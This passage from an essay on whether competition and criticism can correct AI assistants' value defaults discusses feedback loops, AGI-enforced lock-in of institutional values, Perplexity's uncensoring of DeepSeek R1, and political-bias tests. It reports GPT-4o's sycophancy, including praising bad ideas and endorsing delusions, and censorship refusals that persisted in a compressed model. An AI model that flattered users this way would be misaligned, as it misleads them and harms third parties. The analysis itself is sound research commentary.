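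A new version differs from the old one in more than its training data, so a change in what users write about doesn't show that the model had learned from users like them. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain what caused the drops, and call the evidence early-stage. Their measure tracks which concepts people mention, not what they think about them. If one user argues for abortion and another against it, their messages may contain the same concepts, so a population could lose all its disagreement on the subject with no change in the score.

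Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis on other data, and there are reasons to be careful with WildChat. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a later and larger release of it with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and concluded that WildChat contains too many highly skilled users and too many automated requests to represent ordinary use. Individual Copilot users hardly changed their habits over six months. The changes across all users were about three times as large, and came mainly from newcomers who behaved differently from earlier users. A similar change in who the users are could produce a trend in WildChat's totals even if nobody's outlook narrowed.

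*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that nearly 95 percent of users in the larger release had only one conversation, and that all of them knew others would see what they wrote. Someone who visits once can't take part in a feedback loop on that site, although they may use ChatGPT elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues reduced these problems by removing many automated requests and following heavy users separately, but their results for those users are among their weakest. The WildChat data are at best a hint that the loop exists, and they don't show whether it is strong enough to hold a value in place.

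### An assistant that remembers who you were

Tomašev and colleagues model values directly. In their model, people learn from experience and from each other. As the world changes, different values come to serve people better. Users gradually adapt, but their personal assistants slow them down because each assistant's picture of its user is always slightly out of date.

If the world changes at a steady pace, the user trails behind it by

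(1 + the assistant's influence ÷ its speed of learning) ÷ the user's speed of learning.

With the paper's default settings, the influence and the assistant's speed are both 0.1 and the user's speed is 0.05. The user is then 40 steps behind the world, compared with 20 without an assistant. If the assistant updated its picture five times as fast, the delay would fall to 24 steps.

Sudden changes are worse. In one simulation, a large shock left users who were strongly influenced by their assistants far out of date, yet they used the assistants as much as before. People in the model use an assistant less when it disagrees with them, but here the assistants were out of date in the same way as the users. The paper calls this a trust trap. It matters for the remediability argument because an entrepreneur with a better assistant needs customers who are dissatisfied with their current one.

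In David's sense of the term, these users aren't locked in, although the paper describes them that way. In its basic equations, a user always catches up with the world if the world stops changing. The gap between user and world halves about every 14 steps without an assistant and, after an initial adjustment, about every 90 steps with a strongly influential one. That delay could still be a serious loss, of the kind David wanted economists to add up along the whole path.

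The delay can also spread to institutions if they adapt to what people think. If they follow public opinion as fast as people learn from the world, the default assistant would slow society's change from a half to a third of the pace that outside forces alone would produce. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation and compare it to Arthur's work and to the economist Douglass North's argument that high transaction costs keep inefficient institutions in place.

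All these results assume that the world is moving in the right direction. The paper concedes that the model can't distinguish a society outgrowing a prejudice from one abandoning human rights, and that in the second case an assistant loyal to people's old values might protect them.

### Removing the shocks

None of these models shows that a value would last for centuries. In the past, new technologies, wars and the deaths of powerful people have eventually disrupted most arrangements, much as factory cloth may have ended footbinding in the villages. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that this could change.

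The essay draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which describes how an institution's values might be preserved using artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly any mental work that people can. A government or an alliance of governments would train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, and give it control over the machines that do police and military work. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident could destroy them all. As the working systems learned new things, the government or alliance would occasionally restart the original copy and check the working systems against it. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

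Finnveden and his co-authors claim that if developers learn to give an AI exactly the goals they intend, it would be feasible for a dominant institution to keep to its values for millions of years. They do not claim that anyone is likely to do this.

MacAskill adds other ways values could persist. Rulers might live indefinitely, through medicine or as digital copies of themselves. People might alter their own minds so that they could never lose their faith or party loyalty. They could also choose the values of their successors, most of whom would probably be AI systems. Even without a dictator, a well-meaning generation could end moral progress by designing successors who share its views, if that progress depends partly on young people growing up without all their parents' convictions.

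Disruptions would also become rarer. Inventions would stop upsetting the social order once there was little left to invent, and better forecasting would prevent many disasters and political blunders. A world government would have no foreign rivals. If several powers remained, and territory was much easier to defend than to attack, each could hold its own indefinitely. By David's definition, a system leaves lock-in only after an outside shock, so a society that could prevent such shocks might stay locked in forever.

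MacAskill doesn't think rulers would need all this technology from the start. A government that could secure itself for ten years might use those years to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. It works only if the risk of losing power falls fast enough. Suppose a government has a 10 percent chance of losing power during the first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. If the risk halves each period, the government has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. If the risk stays at 10 percent per period, it has only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly lose power eventually.

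His idea of lock-in differs from the economists'. Following Finnveden and his co-authors, he says a feature of society is locked in once its long-run outcome is no longer uncertain. The people in charge might be able to change course but never want to. Such an outcome could be good or bad, and the only people who think it fails the remediability test could be those with no power to remedy it. He isn't confident that any of this will happen. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of the essay, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid improvement in AI, begins within ten years at over one in three.

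The same technology could also help people escape bad arrangements. The essay suggests that countries might sign treaties that AGI would enforce, because both sides could inspect the system and see that it would keep to the terms. Acemoglu's ruler couldn't be bought out because nobody could hold either side to the bargain. An enforcer that both sides trusted would remove that obstacle, but only for people with something to offer the ruler, and only if the ruler agreed to give up control of the enforcer.

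### Would the values stay the same?

The economist Robin Hanson had already criticised an earlier version of this argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He objects that being immortal doesn't make anyone's values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but people keep modifying it, and it tends to stop working properly over time.

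Checking against an original copy partly answers this. A company cannot consult its founders as they were on the first day, whereas a stored AI would be exactly the same in a thousand years. But the AI would still have to judge situations that its designers never imagined. If James Madison could be brought back, he would need a long briefing before he could rule on the privacy of email, and his answer might depend on who briefed him. An institution could avoid this problem by preventing anything really new from happening, but that would have serious drawbacks, and rivals that kept changing might overtake it.

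Hanson also doubts that one power would come to dominate the world, because he thinks immortal beings can compete indefinitely, as bacteria do. He thinks MacAskill's argument depends on a single AI quickly becoming more capable than all of humanity, which he considers unlikely. Even such an AI, he adds, would probably face competition from aliens in a billion years or so. The 2025 essay depends less on this scenario, since it also considers countries that entrench their own values separately and a lasting balance between several powers. But if values differ between countries and people can move or compare results, an inferior value is easier to recognise and leave behind. The case for permanent entrenchment is therefore much stronger under a single world power than under several.

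Hanson's most interesting objection is to MacAskill's remedy. In the book, MacAskill hopes that humanity will postpone irreversible decisions and spend a long time, perhaps centuries, debating which values are best, with institutions strong enough to protect that debate and stop any one culture from overwhelming the others. Hanson replies that a body powerful enough to limit competition between values could also impose its own. He suspects that many people who favour such limits believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose. He also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values in the past.

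MacAskill recognises that people may have to make some institutions permanent to keep everything else open, a difficulty he calls the lock-in paradox. He accepts the risk because competition rewards values for spreading, and a culture can spread because it has more children or a stronger army without being any better. Hanson agrees that competition might eventually make everyone's values alike, but expects this to happen much sooner under a central authority. If he is right, leaving values to compete at least gives people more time to discover which ones they would regret.

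## Would competition between AI developers correct inferior value defaults?

Hanson wants values to go on competing, by which he means competition between whole cultures. AI developers also compete, for money. If one developer's assistant gave better moral advice than the others, it might win their customers, and the market would then correct inferior defaults in the way Liebowitz and Margolis expect it to correct inferior standards. Their main remedy is an owner who profits from the improvement. Claude, unlike religious tolerance, has an owner, Anthropic, which can charge for it. But the assistants on sale also have to differ, and customers have to notice the better default, prefer it and be able to switch to it easily.

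### Entry and switching

Network effects, the main cause of lock-in in Arthur's and David's models, are weak in the choice between AI assistants. An assistant is about as useful to a person whichever one her friends have, so she loses very little by switching alone, unlike a driver who switches sides of the road alone. She can also use two or three assistants at once and compare their answers.

A common interface also makes it easier for businesses to switch models. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* says that Microsoft's in-house reasoning model works with Chat Completions, a widely used format for sending requests to a model. A company whose software already uses that format can try the new model without rewriting much code, though it will want to test again before using the model with customers.

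New competitors do arrive, and some are cheap. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, nearly matched the performance of OpenAI's leading reasoning models with R1 at a much lower cost, and Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies buy, lost $589 billion of market value in a day. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the numbers that determine its behaviour, run the model and retrain it.

American firms have quickly adopted Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, have used them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated the trend with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, attributes it to the models' low cost, easy customization and performance close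 to that of the best models.

This is good evidence that firms will change models when they have a reason to, but the reasons were price and performance, not values. DoorDash would have little reason to choose a model for its inventory based on how it answers questions about assisted dying.

The committee chairmen also warn that removing Chinese models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions, as it did with telephone network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. They want the country to build American alternatives, so they have some reason to stress the danger. Software is easier to replace than equipment on thousands of masts. Still, even a model that was cheap to adopt can be fairly expensive to replace, because a company that has retrained it on its own data and built products around it would have to redo part of that work.

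Individuals also have switching costs. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai 2026), a study of posts by users of OpenAI's GPT-4o, people describe learning the model's quirks and building their working methods around its answers. An assistant that remembers past conversations raises these costs. ChatGPT users can reduce the loss by downloading their old conversations and giving them to another system, but they can't recover the months spent learning how to get good answers from one particular model.

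A user who dislikes only the default may not need to switch assistants. She can instruct hers to argue with her, or to give its opinion on assisted dying instead of presenting both sides. This is easier than any remedy typists or railways had, but people may still not use it. Computer users can change their keyboard layout to Dvorak for free, and hardly any do. Instructions help people who already know what they want, but a value default has the most influence on people who have never thought about the question.

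### Retraining DeepSeek R1

The clearest case of one company correcting another's value default involves DeepSeek's model R1. Chinese law requires developers to build models that uphold "Core Socialist Values", and R1 avoided subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Perplexity, an American AI search company, wanted to use R1's reasoning, but refusing to discuss Tiananmen is an obvious defect in a search service. Because R1's weights were public, Perplexity could retrain the model without asking DeepSeek.

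The newsletter article *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how Perplexity trained R1 to answer questions about topics censored in China. Experts listed about 300 such topics, and Perplexity trained a classifier, a program that sorts text, to spot questions about them. The company collected 40,000 of these questions, wrote a factual answer to each in R1's style of step-by-step reasoning, and trained R1 further on the results. It called the new model R1 1776 and released it for free.

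Perplexity then put 1,000 questions on censored subjects to several models and had people and AI systems judge the answers.

| Model | Share of sensitive questions censored |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 5% |
| o3-mini | about 1% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| R1 1776 | 0% |

The retraining hardly affected the model's other abilities. Its score on a set of competition math problems fell from 80.96 to 79.8 percent, and its scores on three other public tests changed by a few tenths of a point. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the model's download page, describes the model's answers as "unbiased, accurate, and factual".

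If the questions were typical, finding no censored answers in 1,000 makes a true rate above about 0.3 percent unlikely, but the result applies only to questions of that kind, put to that version of the model. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, looked for subjects that a smaller version of R1 1776 would refuse to discuss. The model passed at full precision, but a compressed copy, which stores each of its numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 to save computing power, refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the full version would discuss. When asked about Tiananmen, the compressed copy apologised and said it couldn't answer.

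Perplexity was running a compressed version of the model in its service, so customers still got some of the refusals it had advertised as removed. A Perplexity engineer confirmed this, and the company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Outside researchers with no product to sell reported the fault, although Perplexity had strong reason to find it and had tested for it.

*MAI-DS-R1* reports that Microsoft also retrained R1, using about 350,000 examples in many languages on subjects where people had reported bias, and another 110,000 on safety. Microsoft's version unblocked 99.3 percent of 3,300 previously blocked questions in 11 languages, matching Perplexity's R1 1776, and its answers were more to the point. (The page says "blocked", which must be a slip for "unblocked".) Microsoft also found that R1 1776 had become markedly worse at mathematical reasoning in Chinese, which Perplexity's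 published tests had not shown.

So two companies made the same correction within months, and the second improved on the first. Few people seem to have wanted the improvement. Hugging Face, which hosts both models, has shown monthly downloads of 57,030 for R1 1776 and 284 for Microsoft's model, though perhaps not for the same month. According to *MAI DS R1*, a page on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, no provider has offered Microsoft's version since 12 December 2025. Better models had overtaken R1 by then, so the low use is weak evidence about demand for uncensored answers.

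The retraining should still count for a lot as a private remedy. It was quick, no government ordered it, and it cost a tiny fraction of what building a model from scratch would have. But it had unusual advantages. DeepSeek had published the weights, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4o in this way. The defect was easy to see once someone asked about it. And Perplexity's customers already agreed that an assistant should say what happened in 1989, so nobody had to argue about the standard.

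It is harder to imagine a company doing the same for a default that its customers share. If most users think a certain group of people don't matter much, and their assistant's answers reflect that view, they won't see a defect that a competitor could advertise fixing. R1 1776 also didn't reach the people for whom DeepSeek's default matters most, because a company in China can't lawfully sell it as a replacement for R1, however many people there might prefer it.

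Someone also had to decide what the new answers would say. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that Perplexity did not disclose the source of those answers. This may not matter much for questions about the events of 1989, because historians can check the answers. But if a company retrained a model on abortion or immigration, it would be replacing one set of values with another, and customers would want to know whose values the model had been given.

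### What buyers can see

A customer who cares about assisted dying can ask three assistants the same question and compare their answers in a few minutes. Other differences are much harder to find. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1's treatment of the 99 topics that Chinese censors had removed most often from a collection of articles. For nearly all of them, the reasoning that R1 wrote before answering contained many more words related to the topic than the answer did. A reader who saw only the fluent answer would have no sign that anything was missing.

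Rare differences are also easy to miss in a trial. Suppose two assistants give importantly different advice in one conversation out of 200. Someone who tries 50 conversations with one of them has about a 22 percent chance of encountering such a case, and would have to ask the other assistant the same question to recognize it. The House committee makes a similar point about companies, warning that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect.

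Often the buyer is not the user. When Airbnb chooses a model to help its customers, they may not know which one it is. A company has good reason to check that the model is polite and doesn't promise refunds it can't give. It has less reason to check whether the model tends to favor hosts or guests over thousands of disputes, and if it found out, it might not choose the default that an impartial judge would.

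### Users who prefer to be agreed with

Competition would work against better defaults if customers preferred worse ones. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports studies in which people read or held conversations with AI systems that were either sycophantic (flattering and agreeing with the user) or non-sycophantic. In both kinds of study, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality, although the studies also found that such answers could impair their judgment.

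Even nine percent can matter, because developers compare versions of a model on very large numbers of conversations. If users prefer the more flattering of two versions in only 52 percent of 10,000 comparisons, a developer can be confident that the preference is real, because chance alone would produce such a lead only about once in 30,000 tries. A developer that always released the higher-rated version would release the more flattering one, and could do so again with the next pair, without anyone deciding that flattery was good.

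People also find it hard to tell flattery from good advice, because they already agree with a flattering answer. A typist can compare two keyboards by timing herself on each, but a man who asks two assistants whether he was right to stop speaking to his brother has no comparable measure. The assistant that assures him he was right will seem more perceptive to him.

Events in August 2025 suggest how strong such preferences can become. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it made the new model the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o was known for its warmth, and OpenAI had withdrawn one update to it that April for being too flattering. Users protested at once under the hashtag #Keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Within days OpenAI restored the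 model for paying customers. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company had underestimated how much people cared about GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways".

Lai analysed 1,482 posts from the nine days around the change. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. Many objected above all to having no choice. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Users' rights came up more often in posts that described the change as forced.

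Lai uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (taking one's business elsewhere) and voice (staying and complaining). Markets are supposed to work mainly through exit. The protesters used both. Some talked of getting used to Google's Gemini, and *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some ended their subscriptions. But the people most attached to GPT-4o could not get it from anyone else, so complaining was more useful to them than leaving.

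The posts came from only 381 accounts, all writing in English on one platform, and people may exaggerate their grief in public, so the posts can't show what ChatGPT's users in general wanted. They do show that a determined minority can get a large developer to reverse a decision in less than a week.

GPT-4o's return lasted about six months. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. It also said that the protests had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the assistant is. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the number of remaining users at about 100,000. The 0.1 percent figure somewhat understates demand, because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying users. If 5 percent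 of users paid, for example, about 2 percent of those who could choose GPT-4o did so.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) considers why companies may keep systems longer than is technically optimal when people are attached to them. Liebowitz and Margolis would presumably answer that technical quality is only part of what customers pay for. If people valued GPT-4o's companionship more than GPT-5's better reasoning, bringing it back was no more a mistake than buying VHS for its longer playing time. On that view, OpenAI misjudged what its customers wanted, and market pressure corrected the error.

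That description is fair if the standard is what users want now. If a good assistant is one that helps people see their situation accurately, the same events look worse, because customers were pressing the company to keep a model known for agreeing with them. The protest doesn't show which description is better. The adjustable tone of the later models may have given people warmth with less flattery. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the remaining GPT-4o users complained about this, since OpenAI had designed the newer models to discourage the kind of relationship they had formed.

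### Harm to people who aren't customers

If flattery harmed only the person being flattered, competition might correct it. People who regretted a decision might blame the assistant that had encouraged it, and a rival could advertise its candour. Employers have an even better reason to pay for candour, because a firm whose engineers hear that every design is excellent will bear the cost when the designs fail. Microsoft says it fitted the default style of MAI-Thinking-1 to the needs of businesses, and in engineering those needs may well include being told when something is wrong.

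But the sycophancy experiments also found a loss of prosocial intentions, the willingness to act for the good of others. The man who has stopped speaking to his brother, for example, might gain 2 more from a flattering assistant than from a candid one, while his brother loses 5 because the two never make up. The candid assistant would then be better by 3 in total, but no developer can earn that 3, because the man prefers flattery and his brother isn't buying anything. Farmers who spray are in much the same position.

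Competition makes this problem worse, if it has any effect. A developer with no rivals could make its assistant a little more candid than customers liked, but one with several rivals would lose some of those customers to whichever company flattered them more.

Many moral questions are about people who are not customers. An assistant's default on prison conditions matters most to prisoners, who mostly can't use one, and its default on climate policy matters a great deal to people not yet born. Footbinding was similar in that parents chose it for their daughters. Customers sometimes care about the people affected and will pay for an assistant that takes their interests into account, but then competition corrects the default only to the extent that customers care.

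### How different are the rivals?

Having many AI assistants to choose from is of little use if they all give the same answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests, each with many reasonable answers, to more than 70 models. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were on a scale with a maximum of 1. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

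Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2, as their baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this baseline is too low, because two answers to the same request share a subject and a vocabulary even if they express different ideas. They found that answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of about 0.7. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

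Neither team knows how similar people's answers would be. Asked for a metaphor about time, 15 newer models from three companies mentioned a river in about 80 percent of their answers, but people have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers on a small scale, but gave up on using them because they suspected that most of the people they had paid had got the answers from an AI. That suspicion is also relevant to the worry about a loop between people and models.

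They also found that rewording a request made the answers more varied. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, although the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. A developer could add such an instruction for all users, so uniform answers may be easy to remedy if a developer wants to.

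The evidence on values is more mixed than the evidence on metaphors and phone cases. The 2025 comparison of moral foundations found a tilt that most models share, but also differences between companies. Rager and colleagues found that the models they examined refused similar requests about illegal activities but differed strongly on politics. In Perplexity's test, the share of censored answers ranged from 0 to 85 percent. Models vary where governments or companies want different things, but it is less clear that they vary much where nobody has made a decision and every developer relies on similar data.

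Jiang and colleagues offer one reason why training might make models more alike. They collected 31,250 human judgments of answers, 25 for each case, and compared them with the scores given by reward models, which are programs that grade answers during training. The scores matched people's ratings less well where people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. A developer that trains on such scores may satisfy an average taste that few people have, and its competitors may do the same.

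Jiang and colleagues could not establish why different companies' models resemble each other, because the companies keep their training methods secret. They suggest that developers may share data sources or may have trained on text generated by other models. The House committee goes further, asserting that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, some of the new competitors are partly copies of the old ones. But copying a model's skills does not necessarily copy all its values, since R1's political refusals certainly did not come from American models.

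### Several advisers instead of one

In the kind of loop that Qiu and colleagues describe, with one AI adviser, an error grows when the number of people, times the AI's trust in them, times their trust in the AI, is above 1. The researchers' general theorem covers any pattern of trust, so we can use it to calculate whether having several advisers would stop the loop.

With 100 people, one adviser and both trusts set at 0.12, the total weight is 100 × 0.12 × 0.12, or 1.44. With four advisers, each still learns from all 100 people, but the people divide their trust evenly, giving each adviser 0.03. An error at one adviser therefore reaches each person with a weight of 0.03. Each of the four advisers then picks it up from 100 people at 0.12, so it reaches each adviser with a weight of 100 × 0.03 × 0.12, or 0.36. Across all four, the total is again 1.44. With *M* advisers, the error splits into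 *M* parts that add up to the same total, and the threshold doesn't change.

If each adviser instead has 25 people to itself and learns only from them, an error comes back with a weight of 25 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.36. No other advisers pick up the rest, so errors die out. With *M* advisers of equal size, this weight falls by a factor of *M*.

The two arrangements differ both in whom people listen to and in whom the advisers learn from. Working out the remaining combinations shows which of these makes the difference:

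| | Each adviser learns from all 100 people | Each adviser learns from a different 25 people |
|---|---|---|
| People divide their trust among all four advisers | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| Each person trusts only one adviser | 1.44 | 0.36 |

In this model, the error doesn't grow, because each adviser learns from different people. Whether customers stay loyal or shop around makes no difference.

Consulting assistants from four firms can even do more damage than consulting one firm's assistant. The first row assumes that someone who consults four advisers trusts each a quarter as much. If she instead gives each one the full 0.12, because four agreeing assistants look like four independent opinions, the number for advisers that learn from everyone rises to 5.76.

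Having many firms does not help if one of them is very large. With trusts of 0.12, a firm that learns from its own users crosses the threshold once it has 70 of the 100 people, however many small rivals share the other 30.

Learning from competitors has a similar effect. Suppose the four advisers have separate users, but each also places some trust in the other three advisers' estimates, as when one model is trained on another's answers. Errors grow again if each adviser's trust in each of the others exceeds about 0.21, the point where 0.36 plus three times that trust equals 1. This happens even though the firms share no customers.

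The advantage of separate users also depends on how much weight an adviser gives each of them. A firm with a quarter of the people might compensate by giving each person four times the weight. With a trust of 0.48 in each of its 25 users, it is back at 1.44. Qiu and colleagues argue similarly that assistants that adapt to individuals only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Where values are at stake instead of facts, separate groups might each settle on a different view and stay there, though people would at least have other views to compare with their own.

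The number of developers matters less than whether their models learn from independent sources. Some developers try to keep their sources independent. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* reports that Microsoft first trained MAI-Thinking-1 on about 30 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Most of the text was written by people, much of it was licensed, and Microsoft avoided text generated by AI. Microsoft says it did this because a model trained on another model's output inherits things from that model. But people who use ChatGPT also write the articles and code that Microsoft licenses, so the separation can't be complete.

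Competition may not reward a developer for finding its own data. Suppose one firm serves all 100 people, with trusts of 0.12, and a newcomer wins 31 of them. If neither firm learns from the other's users, the number falls to 0.45 for the newcomer's customers and to 0.99 for the 69 who stayed. Everyone is then below the threshold, including people who will never pay the newcomer anything. The newcomer bears the cost of finding its own data, while a rival that trains on the incumbent's answers saves that money and can charge less.

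## Would criticism and public rules correct inferior value defaults?

Outside researchers with nothing to sell reported refusals that remained in Perplexity's compressed version of R1, and Perplexity fixed them. Criticism of this kind could correct defaults that no competitor would profit from changing. But somebody has to notice the behavior, judge it to be a fault, trace it to the AI system and persuade someone who can change the system. If each of these four steps had an independent 80 percent chance of success, criticism would correct only about 41 percent of faults.

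### Five days in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. Several journalists who wanted to write about the episode contacted the programmer Simon Willison, who called it "a big story" (Willison, 2025).

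OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's response. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The critics had several advantages. Most of them had used the earlier version only days before, so they could tell that ChatGPT had changed and roughly when. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the critics didn't have to establish that flattery was bad. OpenAI also still had the old version and could restore it.

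OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the good results over the testers' concerns. It has since promised to add such tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

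Trial users rated the flattering version of GPT‑4o more highly, as one would expect if people prefer to be agreed with. Public criticism therefore corrected a default that OpenAI's measure of customer demand had supported. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. People may enjoy flattering answers at first but object to them after a week.

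A developer running a small trial can also miss rare harms, just as a customer comparing assistants can. These harms are easier to notice once the model is widely used. Suppose an assistant endorses a delusion in one conversation out of 10,000. OpenAI put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. If each had one conversation, the assistant would endorse a delusion in 50,000 of them. Somebody will notice a fault that common if it is shocking enough. A slightly slanted answer about prison conditions is not shocking, so it could turn up far more often without anyone posting it online.

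### If the change had been slow

The same amount of flattery could have arrived gradually. Suppose reviewers rate flattery from 0 to 100 and notice only differences of 5 or more between consecutive versions. They will object to one update that adds 20 points but not to twenty updates that add 1 point each, although the assistant ends up equally flattering. By the twentieth update, hardly anybody remembers the original, and many users never tried it.

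This may already have happened on a small scale. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year when it withdrew the latest one and restored the previous version. The reversal removed only what the latest update had added, so any flattery that had built up earlier remained.

A developer could guard against gradual change by keeping an old version and comparing every new one with it. In the example, the fifth small update would then set off the alarm. But the alarm would also go off if the developer had made the assistant 5 points more candid, so someone would still have to decide which version was better. Users may not be much help, because people who can no longer get a more candid assistant may stop wanting one, as in Elster's account of adaptive preferences.

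### What counts as neutral

Almost nobody defended the April update, but people disagree widely about what political slant is and how much of it is a fault. Researchers were measuring it before the large developers published detailed tests of their own. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues introduced OpinionQA, which compares models' answers with opinion polls. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* reports their finding that certain models often expressed the dominant view of some groups and underrepresented others. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as leaning left. It also found that a small change to the prompt produced more neutral answers, which more users trusted.

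OpenAI responded with a test of its own in October 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions. On immigration, for instance, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. One charged version asks why the country funds "racist border militarization", and another says that the country "is being invaded". GPT-5 then marks each answer for five kinds of bias:

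- dismissing the user's view,
- amplifying it,
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own,
- covering one side more fully than the other,
- refusing to discuss the subject without a good reason.

On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, two older models had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Calm questions produced little bias, charged questions produced more, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers presumably had nothing to do with politics. If 1 percent of all answers were political, the estimate would allow for bias in up to 1 percent of the political ones.

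Anthropic followed in November. Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration was then intensifying its campaign against "woke AI", so it is hard to tell how much the developers were responding to researchers and how much to the government.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics to test models for even-handedness. The requests in each pair come from opposite sides, for example one about Democratic health policy and one about Republican health policy. A model gets a low score if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Differences of a few points mean little, because Anthropic ran some models with their system prompts and others without, and found that system prompts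 can noticeably change the result.

The two tests can rate the same model differently. Suppose an assistant tells conservatives that liberals are ruining the country and tells liberals the reverse, with equal energy and equally good evidence. It could do well on Anthropic's main measure, which compares the two answers, though a second measure records whether answers acknowledge opposing views. It would do badly on OpenAI's test, which penalises amplifying the user's stance.

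Other measures rest on other ideas of neutrality. Applied to assisted dying, they ask for different things:

| Measure | What a neutral assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's even-handedness | Help opponents and supporters equally well |
| OpenAI's objectivity | Explain both cases calmly and give no opinion of its own |
| OpinionQA | Give answers that match how the public divides |
| Hall and colleagues' user ratings | Give an answer that users do not see as slanted |

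Each of these standards for an assistant's defaults has a reasonable defence. Helping all sides equally respects people's right to make their own case, and withholding opinions limits the influence of an unelected company. Matching the polls gives every group its share of the answers. User ratings can reveal slants in tone that the developer's own staff might miss. But the standards can conflict. If 70 percent of the public favours assisted dying, an assistant can't both match the public and give no opinion.

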